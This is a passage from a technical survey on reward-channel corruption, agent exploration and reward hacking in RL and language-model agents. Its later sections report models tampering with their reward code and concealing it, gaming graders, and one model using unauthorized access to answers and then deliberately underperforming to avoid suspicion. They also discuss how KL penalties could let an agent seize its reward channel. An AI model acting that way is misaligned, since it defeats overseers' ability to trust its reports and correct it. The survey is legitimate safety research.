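Sharpening a posterior to raise game scores could also change whether an agent tests its reward channel. In the worked example, the odds against the signal hypothesis are 99 to 1. If sharpening acted directly on these odds, a temperature of 0.5 would square them, as in the earlier case of overconfidence, and a temperature of 0.1 would raise them to about 10²⁰ to 1. A Thompson sampling agent would then almost certainly never run the test. If the agent already thought the signal hypothesis more likely than not, the same sharpening would make it almost certain to tamper on its first step.

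## Experiments in which the reward signal can be corrupted, hidden or bought

Unlike in the simulations described so far, the agent in some experiments may receive a false number, choose who tells it what its goal is, or have to pay to see its reward. Each experiment captures only part of the problem with the box and the camera, because its designers have already decided which reward hypothesis the agent acts on.

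### When any reading could be false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defined the corrupt-reward decision process. Every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the observed reward that the agent receives. Regret depends only on the true reward. In one example, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, so it observes a reward of 1 whatever the true reward is.

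If any reading could be false in any way, no agent can be sure of doing well. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 in the kitchen. These readings may be accurate, or the sensor may always report 1 minus the true reward, making the true rewards 0 and 0.4. Both explanations always predict the same observations, so the robot can never tell which is right. Over 100 steps, the shower is worth either 100 points or 0, and the kitchen either 60 or 40. Staying in either room could therefore lose the robot 40 points compared with staying in the other. Dividing its time equally limits the loss to 20 points under either explanation, and no other strategy has a smaller worst-case loss. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in general, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

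They then made the problem easier by assuming that only a few states can be corrupt, that high rewards are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They considered two Bayes-optimal planners. One maximizes observed reward, as if it had accepted the signal hypothesis. The other maximizes true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence, as in the version of the world-state hypothesis that treats the record as a measurement.

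Both planners can still lose almost the maximum on every step. Once each planner has tried every state, it settles in one. Its observations are also compatible with a world in which that state has the lowest true reward and another has the highest, which requires only two corrupt states. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the loss can reach 0.99 per step. An exact posterior doesn't help the second planner, because nothing it observes shows which states are corrupt.

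### A grid with one false tile

Everitt and colleagues tested simpler agents on a 25-tile grid in AIXIjs, the software behind the maze simulations. One corrupt tile gave an observed reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9. Empty tiles gave 0.1. Each agent took a million steps, and the researchers repeated every simulation 100 times.

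Two of the agents used a basic form of Q-learning, which has no posterior. One chose a random action 10 percent of the time, and the other used softmax, which makes actions with higher estimated values more likely to be chosen. The third agent was a quantilizer. It wandered until it had visited every tile, picked a tile at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stayed there. The table shows the average true reward per step.

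| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning, softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

The first Q-learning agent observed a reward of about 0.92 per step but earned almost no true reward, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. To end up there, it only had to step on the tile and observe a higher reward, without any theory about its reward channel.

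The quantilizer did much better when goal tiles outnumbered the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, an agent choosing evenly among the five high-reward tiles would earn 0.72 on average, which is close to the measured results, but it would settle permanently on the corrupt tile in about one run in five. With one goal tile, an even choice would earn 0.45 at all three values of δ, because the agent would be choosing between the same two tiles each time. The results of 0.133 and 0.049 are too low to be due to chance, so the simulated agent probably didn't choose evenly.

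Choosing at random among states is safer than choosing at random among actions. Suppose one action leads to an honest state worth slightly less than 1, and 99 other actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1. An agent that takes random actions nearly always reaches the corrupt state. A quantilizer chooses at random between the two states, so it picks the honest one half the time.

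None of these agents could distinguish the two reward hypotheses. The Q-learning agents maximized the reward they observed, and the quantilizer only limited how strongly it optimized that reward.

### A second place to look

An agent on this grid can observe a tile's reward only while standing on the tile, so nothing contradicts an inflated reading. Everitt and colleagues show that richer data can solve this problem. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt, and the agent can observe both rewards from either state. If it sees 0 for the first and 1 for the second from both states, those must be the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. An agent that observes only the reward of its current state couldn't rule out that both true rewards are 0 or that both are 1.

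More generally, suppose at most *q* states are corrupt. The agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* states, because most of those readings must be right. For example, the household robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. When true rewards can be learned this way, the average regret per step of a Bayes-optimal planner that seeks true reward shrinks toward zero.

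The researchers proved this gain as a theorem but didn't simulate it. Their limit on the learning time is also very loose, at about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps for a 25-tile grid with five actions. The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state it asks about. If people everywhere were wrong about showers in the same way, this assumption would fail and the majority would be wrong too.

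The planner in the theorem can identify false reward readings, but its designers have already made true reward its goal. An agent that maximized the observed signal would have no reason to check whether the reward reading in the shower was accurate.

### Agents that choose what they learn

An agent that asks people about its goal may be able to choose whom it asks. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximize it. The paper calls the learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but can't change it. The process is unriggable, a weaker condition, if the agent can't change what it will learn on average.

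An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and the agent is meant to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal so that it is rewarded for losing. White and black each have an even chance of being the rewarded side whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

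In one simulation, the agent is a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. It starts between a pile of money to the north and a stethoscope to the south, with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. The banker reward function gives 10 points for the money, the doctor reward function gives 1 point for the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 points for each move. The first parent the agent visits tells it which function to adopt. Until then, it maximizes the average of the two.

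Armstrong and colleagues compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked. The researchers treated her answer as correct. They ran each version 1,000 times, and both agents used Q-learning with 10 percent random actions.

| Answers the parents would give | Standard agent's plan | Reward by its own count | Correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
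|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks mother, takes money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | takes money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | asks father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer from both, either equally likely | asks father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent starts out certain that its mother will say "banker". It goes to ask her anyway, because only hearing the answer changes its goal. The detour loses it 0.4 points under either reward function.

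In the second case, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoids asking them. Asking its father and fetching the stethoscope would earn it only 0.7 points, while taking the money is worth 4.9 as long as its goal remains undecided. A Bayes-optimal planner with a fixed goal never expects to lose from free information, but this agent does, because the information would change what it is trying to maximize. More exploration wouldn't help, because it would only confirm that asking leads to less reward.

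These errors don't come from approximate beliefs either, because the simulation exactly represents the only three belief states the agent needs (banker, doctor or undecided). Neither agent could test which reward hypothesis was true. The standard agent treats the answer as what makes a goal correct, a role similar to that of the number in the record under the signal hypothesis, while the counterfactual agent treats the answer as evidence about a goal that is already settled.

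Designers could apply the counterfactual method to other sources of reward, such as by telling an agent to maximize the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent could still forge a letter, but it would learn nothing about its goal from the forgery. However, designers must work out a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

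### Paying to see the reward

A reward signal can be accurate but expensive to observe. In a clinical trial, for instance, doctors may need costly tests to find out whether a treatment worked. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that choose on every step whether to pay a fixed cost *c* to see their reward. Rewards count whether or not the agent sees them, so the rules define what the reward is and the agent doesn't have to test this.

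Paying is a pure probe, because the same action without the payment always earns *c* more. Agents that use Thompson sampling or optimism therefore never pay, just as they never pull a lever that only reveals which other lever is best. An ordinary Q-learning agent that explores with random actions also fails, because it learns that paying lowers its reward.

In the worked example, suppose the designers record the agent's reward but deduct 2 points if it looks at the record. The agent gives the signal hypothesis a probability of 0.01 and has 1,000 steps left. An optimistic agent that keeps the signal hypothesis holds up a false reading on every step and never finds out whether this works. Its expected total is 10 points, compared with 600 for honest work. An agent using Thompson sampling tampers on 1 percent of steps for as long as it runs, and its expected total is about 594 points.

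A Bayes-optimal planner would tamper once and pay to see the result if

*p* > (0.6 + *c*) / (0.4*H* + 0.6).

This threshold is 0.0065 here, so the planner runs the test and expects 601.4 points. With 100 steps left, the threshold rises to 0.064 and the planner works instead of testing. Charging for the record therefore discourages a planner from testing, but it can make agents with simpler rules tamper more, because they never learn that tampering has failed.

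Charging an agent to see its reward also moves ordinary bandit problems from easy to hard in the classification described earlier. Without a charge, an agent comparing two nearly equal levers loses only the small difference between them each time it pulls the worse one. With a charge, it also loses *c* each time it looks at the reward.

The best strategy is to pay to observe the reward for a number of steps and then stop permanently, because information becomes less valuable as the remaining time shrinks. Krueger and colleagues proposed a rule for deciding when to stop. The agent estimates how many consecutive observations the second-best lever would need to catch up with the best, and pays only if those observations would cost less than a set multiple of the regret it expects from committing now. In simulations of 10,000 pulls with costs of 2 and 50, this rule came close to the best alternative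 but never beat it, though its performance held up better when the cost changed.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated agents that moved between several states. These agents had an exact posterior over rewards, chose their actions by Thompson sampling and used a separate rule to decide when to accept a penalty for observing a reward. In one environment, the agent had to walk down a long corridor that forked at the end, so only the rewards beyond the fork were worth observing. Rules that estimated how useful it would be to observe each reward did best there. In another corridor, with a reward only at the far end, an agent that never observed rewards did remarkably well when the penalty was large. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this was because the task was difficult and the agent's prior was optimistic.

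### A planner too weak to see the point of looking

A Bayes-optimal planner accepts a penalty to observe its reward whenever the information is worth more than the penalty, but a practical planner may not recognize when that is. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) tested BAMCP, a planner that simulates possible futures using hypotheses drawn from the agent's posterior. With unlimited simulations, BAMCP would find the Bayes-optimal plan.

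The test had two levers, one that gave a reward 20 percent of the time and one that did so 80 percent of the time. The agent lost 0.5 points each time it chose to see a result. The agent tested, BAMCP, had the exact posterior and ran 200,000 simulations per decision. A Bayes-optimal agent with 30 pulls would give up points to see its first few results. BAMCP almost never did, and its score was close to that of an agent choosing at random.

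Paying to see the reward is worthwhile only if the agent uses what it learns, but in most of BAMCP's simulated futures the agent went on to make poor choices that ignored the new information. Paying therefore looked like a waste, so the agent didn't pay and never gathered the real data that would have improved the simulations. BAMCP had a similar weakness in a task where the agent could see rewards for free but benefited from exploring only after many well-chosen steps.

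Schulze and Evans built an improved planner, BAMCP++, that learns from simulated payments within each simulated future and runs several simulations before it dismisses an option. With more than about 15 pulls, it came close to the score of an agent that paid for up to three looks and otherwise always pulled the better lever. On 25 random five-state problems, it averaged 60.2 points, against 55.7 for a simple rule that pays the first few times it tries each action. On the largest problem, which had ten states and 50 attempts, the simple rule scored 42.9 and BAMCP++ scored 32.9, because BAMCP++ had too few simulations to search so many possible futures.

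An agent could have an exact posterior and still skip a worthwhile test of its reward channel because its planner undervalues the result. Designers who saw such an agent leave its camera alone couldn't conclude that it thought the signal hypothesis unlikely, because an agent with the same beliefs and a better planner might run the test.

### A button that reveals the reward

In a monitored decision process, a separate system called the monitor decides whether the agent sees its reward or a blank. The agent can influence the monitor, but seeing the reward can take several steps. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right. The agent starts near the left end and can see what a coin is worth only after pushing a button, for which it loses some reward.

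An optimistic agent initially expects the same high reward from both coins. It takes the left one because it is closer, sees a blank and learns nothing, so its estimate stays high and it takes the same coin on the next attempt. The best long-run plan is to take the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push the button at least once to discover this. Thompson sampling fails for the same reason if pushing the button isn't the best action under any hypothesis.

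Parisi and colleagues replace optimism with directed exploration, which doesn't depend on reward at all:

1. Count how often the agent has taken each action in each state, including each state of the monitor.
2. Choose the least-tried combination as the goal.
3. If ln *t* divided by that combination's count is above a threshold, go and try it.
4. Otherwise, take the action with the highest estimated reward.

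The agent learns to reach each goal by giving itself an internal reward of 1 for getting there. It can always see this reward because it knows where it is and what it has done. Parisi and colleagues prove that, as long as the agent can always get back from wherever it goes, it tries everything infinitely often but spends a shrinking share of its time exploring.

The experiments compared directed exploration with five alternatives, including pure optimism and several methods that gave agents bonuses for rarely tried actions. Every agent kept a running average of the rewards it had seen instead of a posterior. Over 100 runs per setting, directed exploration was the only method that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every environment and monitor. Pure optimism worked very well when rewards were always visible and nothing was random.

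On an empty 6-by-6 grid where the agent could pay to see a reward, the directed agent saw about 7,500 rewards in 15,000 steps, while the other agents saw far fewer. In a test with a button, some of those other agents never tried certain actions while the monitor was on. The comparison didn't include an agent that sought information gain, which could also have had a reason to push the button.

With the researchers' threshold of 0.01, the agent stops exploring at step 10,000 only if it has tried every combination at least 921 times, and in practice it explored throughout. The researchers tested its best policy separately, so these results measure what the agents had learned rather than the reward they received while learning.

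Directed exploration would be a poor choice for an agent that could tamper with its reward, because the agent would try actions it had tried too rarely, whether or not it expected to learn anything about reward from them. In the worked example, the agent would alternate between honest work and false readings for about 1,450 steps, however unlikely the signal hypothesis was and even if the first test had already refuted it.

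### Rewards that stay hidden

Some rewards may never become visible, like those in Kosoy's example. An agent that keeps looking for them wastes time, but one that gives up too soon may miss a reward that is only rarely visible. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two kinds of episode. In "observe" episodes, the agent looks for rewards it has never seen. In "optimize" episodes, it assumes every reward it has never seen is the worst possible, and is optimistic about everything else it is unsure of.

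After each failure, the agent becomes less eager to look for the reward because it lowers its upper estimate of the chance that the next attempt will reveal it. After *N* failures, this estimate is 1 − e^(−*k*/*N*), where *k* is a constant. If *k* is 5, the estimate is 39 percent after 10 failures and 5 percent after 100. In the experiments, the number of observe episodes grew only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

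One test used a grid with a treasure chest worth 1 point, a snake worth −10 and several squares worth −10 whose reward was never shown. The new agent learned to avoid those squares and reach the treasure, even when the monitor revealed the other rewards only 5 percent of the time. The directed explorer kept visiting the squares with hidden rewards, because nothing it observed could correct its random initial guess about them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would eventually have learned the right policy if its initial guesses had been pessimistic. Across 48 benchmarks, the new agent did significantly better than directed exploration in 43 and about as well in the other five. In the test with 5 percent visibility, telling the new agent in advance how the monitor worked reduced the steps it needed by an average of 30 percent.

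A pessimistic agent may miss out on reward, since a square that always shows a blank might contain a greater treasure. Pessimism also wouldn't reliably protect a camera from tampering. Both this method and directed exploration assume a truthful monitor, which shows either the real reward or a blank. A camera covered with a sheet of paper shows a 1, and an agent that believed its monitor was truthful would take this as a real reward, so it couldn't discover that the reading was false.

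Both methods also keep a separate count for each combination of state and action, which limits them to small worlds. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) considers agents that generalize between situations, because a reward model is less widely useful if the agent must observe the reward for every combination.

### Varying beliefs and access together

None of these experiments varied both the approximation of the agent's beliefs and its access to the reward channel. The table shows what each one used.

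| Experiment | How the agent explored | Its beliefs about reward | Its access to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | random actions, softmax or a random choice of state | estimates only, no posterior | free, false on one tile |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 10% random actions | exact, three belief states | through a parent's answer |
| Krueger and colleagues, several states | Thompson sampling plus a payment rule | exact posterior | honest, at a price |
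| Schulze and Evans, main planners | planning by simulation | exact posterior | honest, at a price |
| Parisi and colleagues | directed exploration and five rivals | running averages | honest or blank |
| Kazemipour and colleagues | optimism plus separate observe episodes | running averages, worst case if never seen | honest or blank |

Schulze and Evans came closest, because they varied the planner's quality and made the agent buy observations of its reward, but they kept the posterior exact. Phan and colleagues made the posterior too narrow or too wide, but let the agent see every reward for free. A combined experiment could give agents with exact, narrow and wide posteriors the same camera to cover, and vary whether the record was free, expensive or sometimes false. It would also have to leave the agent unsure whether its goal was the record or the state of the world, which none of these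 designs did.

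## Observations of language-model agents

Unlike the agents described so far, a language-model agent usually has no exploration rule chosen by its designers. It is a neural network that first learned to continue text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it a task and a record of what has happened so far, then carrying out the action it writes next. Any exploration it does comes from its training. Researchers have compared this exploration with the standard rules by giving language models bandit problems and games with a hidden rule to work out.

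### Exploration in bandit problems

Early models explored poorly on their own. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. In 5 of 10 runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the last 50 of 100 steps. An agent that always picks the button with the best average so far fails this way in 48 percent of runs, and Thompson sampling in 1 percent. Of the many combinations of model and prompt tested, only one explored well: GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's results and an instruction to reason step by step.

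Later work found the same greedy behavior in other models. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on a task with ten buttons and 50 steps. The smallest model tried 40 percent of the buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 65 percent. The models tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten steps. Their written reasoning was correct 87 percent of the time, but in 64 percent of those cases they still chose the greedy button.

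Training can raise a model's average reward without making it a reliable explorer. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on five-lever bandits. One version learned to imitate worked examples of UCB, the optimistic method described earlier, and another received a reward whenever its choice matched UCB's. The table covers 64 runs of 300 steps each.

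| Agent | Steps on the best lever | Runs that never pulled the best lever from step 50 on |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 0% |
| Model trained on UCB examples | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Model rewarded for matching UCB | 85.7% | 7.8% |
| UCB itself | 80.6% | 3.1% |
| Thompson sampling | 78.5% | 0% |
| Always the best average so far | 71.7% | 25.0% |

The model rewarded for matching UCB had learned a slightly different formula. UCB's bonus for a lever with *N* pulls is *C*√(ln *t* / *N*) at step *t*. The model's version was *C*√(ln(*N* + 1) / *N*), which doesn't depend on *t*. With *C* at 0.5, as in the experiment, UCB's bonus for a lever with four pulls rises from 0.49 at step 50 to 0.60 at step 300, while the model's stays at 0.32. An agent that explores this way could try tampering with a noisy reward channel a few times, get poor results by chance and never try again.

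Other training methods reward exploration more directly. LaMer, the method in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), trains a model across several attempts at the same task, so an attempt can be worthwhile for what the model learns from it. LaMer improved performance by 11 to 19 percent over ordinary reinforcement learning on two puzzle games and a shopping task. The setting resembles Cohen's example of an agent that plays each unfamiliar video game fifty times.

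Newer models without such training still explored too little. One task in *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) was a search through a branching tree where the branches with good early rewards did not lead to high rewards later. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 58 percent of the highest possible reward, while a program of a few lines reached 94 percent. Models did better when the researchers split the same number of queries among independent attempts, although this can't help an optimal explorer on these tasks. Models have improved since, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now.

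### Choosing experiments

A classic psychology experiment comes closer than bandit scores to measuring whether a model can design a test that separates two explanations. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and has to find the rule behind them by proposing other triples and being told whether they fit. People who guess "even numbers going up by two" tend to propose 8, 10, 12, which fits both that rule and the true one, "any increasing numbers".

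In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models a version of this game, with up to 45 tests per game. Without special instructions, success rates ranged from 6 to 73 percent. Most models mainly proposed triples that fit their current guess. One version of Qwen3 proposed only 14 triples that did not fit its guess for every 100 that did. Prompting the models to consider opposites or counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent.

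*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) explains that when the true rule is broader than the guess, only a test case that does not fit the guess can refute it. The agent with a camera is in this position if it believes the world-state hypothesis but the signal hypothesis is true. It will never discover its mistake by working without tampering, and these models tended to neglect the kind of test that tampering would provide.

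Language-model agents can choose informative tests in some settings. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) used a machine that certain objects switch on, either singly or only together. With four objects there were 32 possible explanations. GPT-5 found the right one in all 24 games where any one of the activating objects was enough, and in 22 of 24 where all of them were needed. Adults who ran their own tests succeeded in 48 of 51 games of the first kind and 34 of 51 of the second. When GPT-5 solved the second, harder version, it used about 10 tests, compared with 11 for the adults who solved it. The weakest model solved that version only once.

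An agent may also have to think of a new hypothesis before it can test it. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) studied this in 14 language models. Earlier failures affected the models' predictions but not their decisions about whether to widen the set of hypotheses. Telling the models how much they would gain by widening it did affect those decisions. An agent with the same weakness might notice that its rewards no longer match the state of the world and still not consider the signal hypothesis.

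### Thompson sampling in words

Designers can also build an explicit exploration rule into a language-model agent. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) divides Thompson sampling among three language models. The first maintains a written summary of the agent's knowledge and uncertainty, which serves as an approximate posterior. For each episode, the second draws one plausible hypothesis from the summary, and the third acts as if that hypothesis were true until the episode ends.

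The quality of the draws depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. On the same five-button problem that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, GPT-4o at a temperature of 1 or below often drew the hypothesis that favored the most successful button so far, as an agent with an overconfident posterior would. At 1.2, it had less regret over 100 steps than ordinary Thompson sampling. If the summary gives a hypothesis a 1 percent chance, the agent therefore won't necessarily act on that hypothesis 1 percent of the time.

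The written prior could also leave out the truth, as when GPT-4o listed possible causes of a problem in a customer service task and sometimes missed the real one. The agent then did no worse than other designs, but did far better once the researchers made sure the list included the real cause. An agent of this kind would have no reason to test its reward channel if its hypotheses never mentioned it.

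### Finding a flaw by chance

An agent can discover a flaw in its reward without any of this reasoning. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which work roughly as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at a task, choosing its words at random according to its current probabilities.
2. A grader, usually a program, scores each attempt.
3. Training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely, and the others less likely.

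The model explores through random sampling. Unlike forced exploration, which picks among all actions evenly, sampling rarely picks actions to which the model assigns low probability. But training includes enough attempts that rare behavior can still appear. Suppose honest work scores 0.6, a flaw in the grader gives a score of 1, and the model exploits the flaw by accident once in a thousand attempts. With 64 attempts at one task, there is a 6 percent chance that at least one exploits the flaw. Over a hundred such tasks, the chance is 99.8 percent.

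If one attempt in 64 exploits the flaw and scores 1.0 while the rest score 0.6, the average score is 0.606. Training then strengthens whatever produced the successful attempt, which is 0.394 above average, and slightly weakens the rest. In the simplest model, with two behaviors and a probability *h* of exploiting the flaw, the average push toward exploiting it is proportional to 0.4*h*(1 − *h*). This push is about 250 times stronger when *h* is one half than when it is one in a thousand, so exploitation can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly.

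The model's behavior at the start of this process resembles Thompson sampling with *p* at 0.001, but here the number is only how often the model takes an action and needn't match any belief about reward. A Thompson sampling agent in the worked example would tamper on every step after one successful test, whereas training changes the model's habits gradually. These differences fit the objection that trained agents need not pursue reward.

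*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) examined 325 training runs on programming problems whose graders had known flaws. It recorded when a model first exploited the flaw in at least half of its attempts. Models that exploited it more often before training didn't always reach that point sooner, and repeated runs with the same settings reached it at different times. Models reached it sooner when they made more attempts per problem, and when easy problems came before hard ones.

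Deng and colleagues predicted the timing of an exploit's spread with a simulator that doesn't represent beliefs. It tracks only the model's chances of producing a correct answer, an exploit or something else on each problem, and how each batch of attempts changes those chances. After they fitted it to ten runs of a small model, it predicted the typical timing for a larger model under new settings with an error of 11 percent, compared with 24 percent for estimates from five real runs under those settings. Beliefs about the grader therefore aren't needed to explain how an exploit spreads, though the models may have had them.

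Comparisons of finished models support the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models on the same tasks. The model with more reinforcement learning exploited flaws in 13.9 percent of cases and the other in 0.6 percent, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). The survey treats this as suggestive evidence about one family of models and warns against comparing rates across different tests. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which adapted simple grid worlds for language models, concludes that standard improvements to exploration may not be enough to prevent such failures.

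### Staying close to a human imitator

Developers often limit how much training can change a model by keeping it close to a base model that imitates human text. They penalize the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, measured in the direction that becomes infinite if the trained model does something to which the base model assigns zero probability. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty may not restrain an advanced agent if the base model is a Bayesian imitator.

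Cohen raised the same weakness about quantilizers. A good imitator gives almost every behavior some probability. If it gives a behavior probability *q*, an agent can switch to that behavior permanently by using ln(1/*q*) nats of its budget once. A total budget of 10 nats therefore allows any behavior to which the imitator gives a probability of at least 1 in 22,026, even if no person would ever behave that way.

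The proof pairs every hypothesis about how people act with a twin, much as the argument about dogmatic priors does. The twin makes the same predictions until some simple event first happens, then predicts a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward. Both hypotheses fit examples of human behavior from before the event equally well. If the change takes 14 extra bits to describe, the twins together have at least 1 in 16,384 of the imitator's probability. An agent that waits for the event can then adopt the plan with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 9.7 nats. The plan will involve seizing the reward channel if that is the best way to earn reward.

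More human examples help very little. As they accumulate, some simple events happen for the first time, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

Another experiment tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral, which served as the base model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral also wrote those replies. With a budget of 20 nats of divergence from the base model over the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student's replies were then empty too, and each earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget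 at the start, because once the conversation had fallen silent, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less reliably.

GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have such a silent teacher. The experiment supports their claim that a small budget can allow a large change in behavior if the new behavior is simple. It doesn't confirm that plans with nearly the maximum reward are simple in general. The agent also didn't need to form any hypothesis about its reward to find the silent strategy.

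Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator mentioned earlier, which leaves some probability unassigned and asks for help when it is uncertain. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses about people assigns to it. If the true hypothesis is among them, an agent close to this imitator is at least as close to the real person. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble as a possible step, but where a catastrophe is possible, they wouldn't rely on one without a strong argument that it covers every important hypothesis. The guarantee would not hold for an ensemble that omitted the true hypothesis.

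### Models that acted on their reward process

Some language models have interfered with their rewards or tried to satisfy their graders at their developers' expense. Such an act is a deliberate test of the reward channel only if it meets three criteria:

- The agent considers rival hypotheses about what its reward is.
- It chooses the act because the hypotheses predict different results.
- Its later behavior depends on the result.

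A Bayes-optimal planner in the worked example meets all three conditions for a deliberate test. A Thompson sampling agent considers rival hypotheses and uses the result, but it tampers because tampering would be best under the hypothesis it drew, not because of what it would learn. An agent can therefore test tampering without doing so deliberately. The exploits that Deng and colleagues studied require even less of the agent. The result affects later behavior, but only because the training algorithm changes the model.

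The best-known early case is Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), which trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty, then gave it access to code that set its reward. The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid what it had done in seven of them. A model without the earlier training never tried to change its reward in 100,000 trials. Anthropic had told the model that it was in training and given it a private space for reasoning. The paper did not claim that models in everyday use would behave this way.

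This was reward tampering, but there is little reason to call it a deliberate test. The model could read in the code what its edit would do, so it didn't need to make the edit to find out. The opportunity also came at the end of the series, so the result couldn't change its behavior on a later task.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides better evidence that beliefs about reward can guide a model. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise.

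They applied this method to two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and without safety training. The later version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The earlier version broke it 40 percent and 24 percent of the time. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over training, although the trend varied between tasks.

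The later version acted on its beliefs about the grader, as an agent that accepts the signal hypothesis would, but it wasn't testing them. The researchers had supplied those beliefs, and the model broke the promise in order to satisfy the grader, not to find out what it rewarded. The experiment also measured only a single choice, not what the model did after learning its score.

Exploits that a model finds by chance during training might lead to this kind of reward-seeking, even if the model started with no beliefs about its reward. Højmark and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, with a version that others had trained to exploit flaws in tests. The average effect of beliefs about the grader was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the trained version.

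Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's reports that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and shaped their answers accordingly. In another reported case, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The Mythos model considered both that somebody would check and that nobody would, but it chose an answer that would look acceptable either way. To test which was true, it would have needed an answer that led to different results in the two cases.

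None of these cases meets all three criteria. GPT-5's tests of the machine and its objects come closest, since they narrowed down rival explanations and the final answer depended on the results. But the researchers had asked the model to investigate, and the machine was unrelated to the model's own reward.

### What written reasoning can show

Written reasoning can show that a model has considered a hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence of why the model acted. The two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of the transcripts from one set of tests, but took actions aimed at a grader in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of transcripts, a model acted this way without writing about the grader. Højmark and colleagues add that even when reasoning is present, it often doesn't clearly match the final action.

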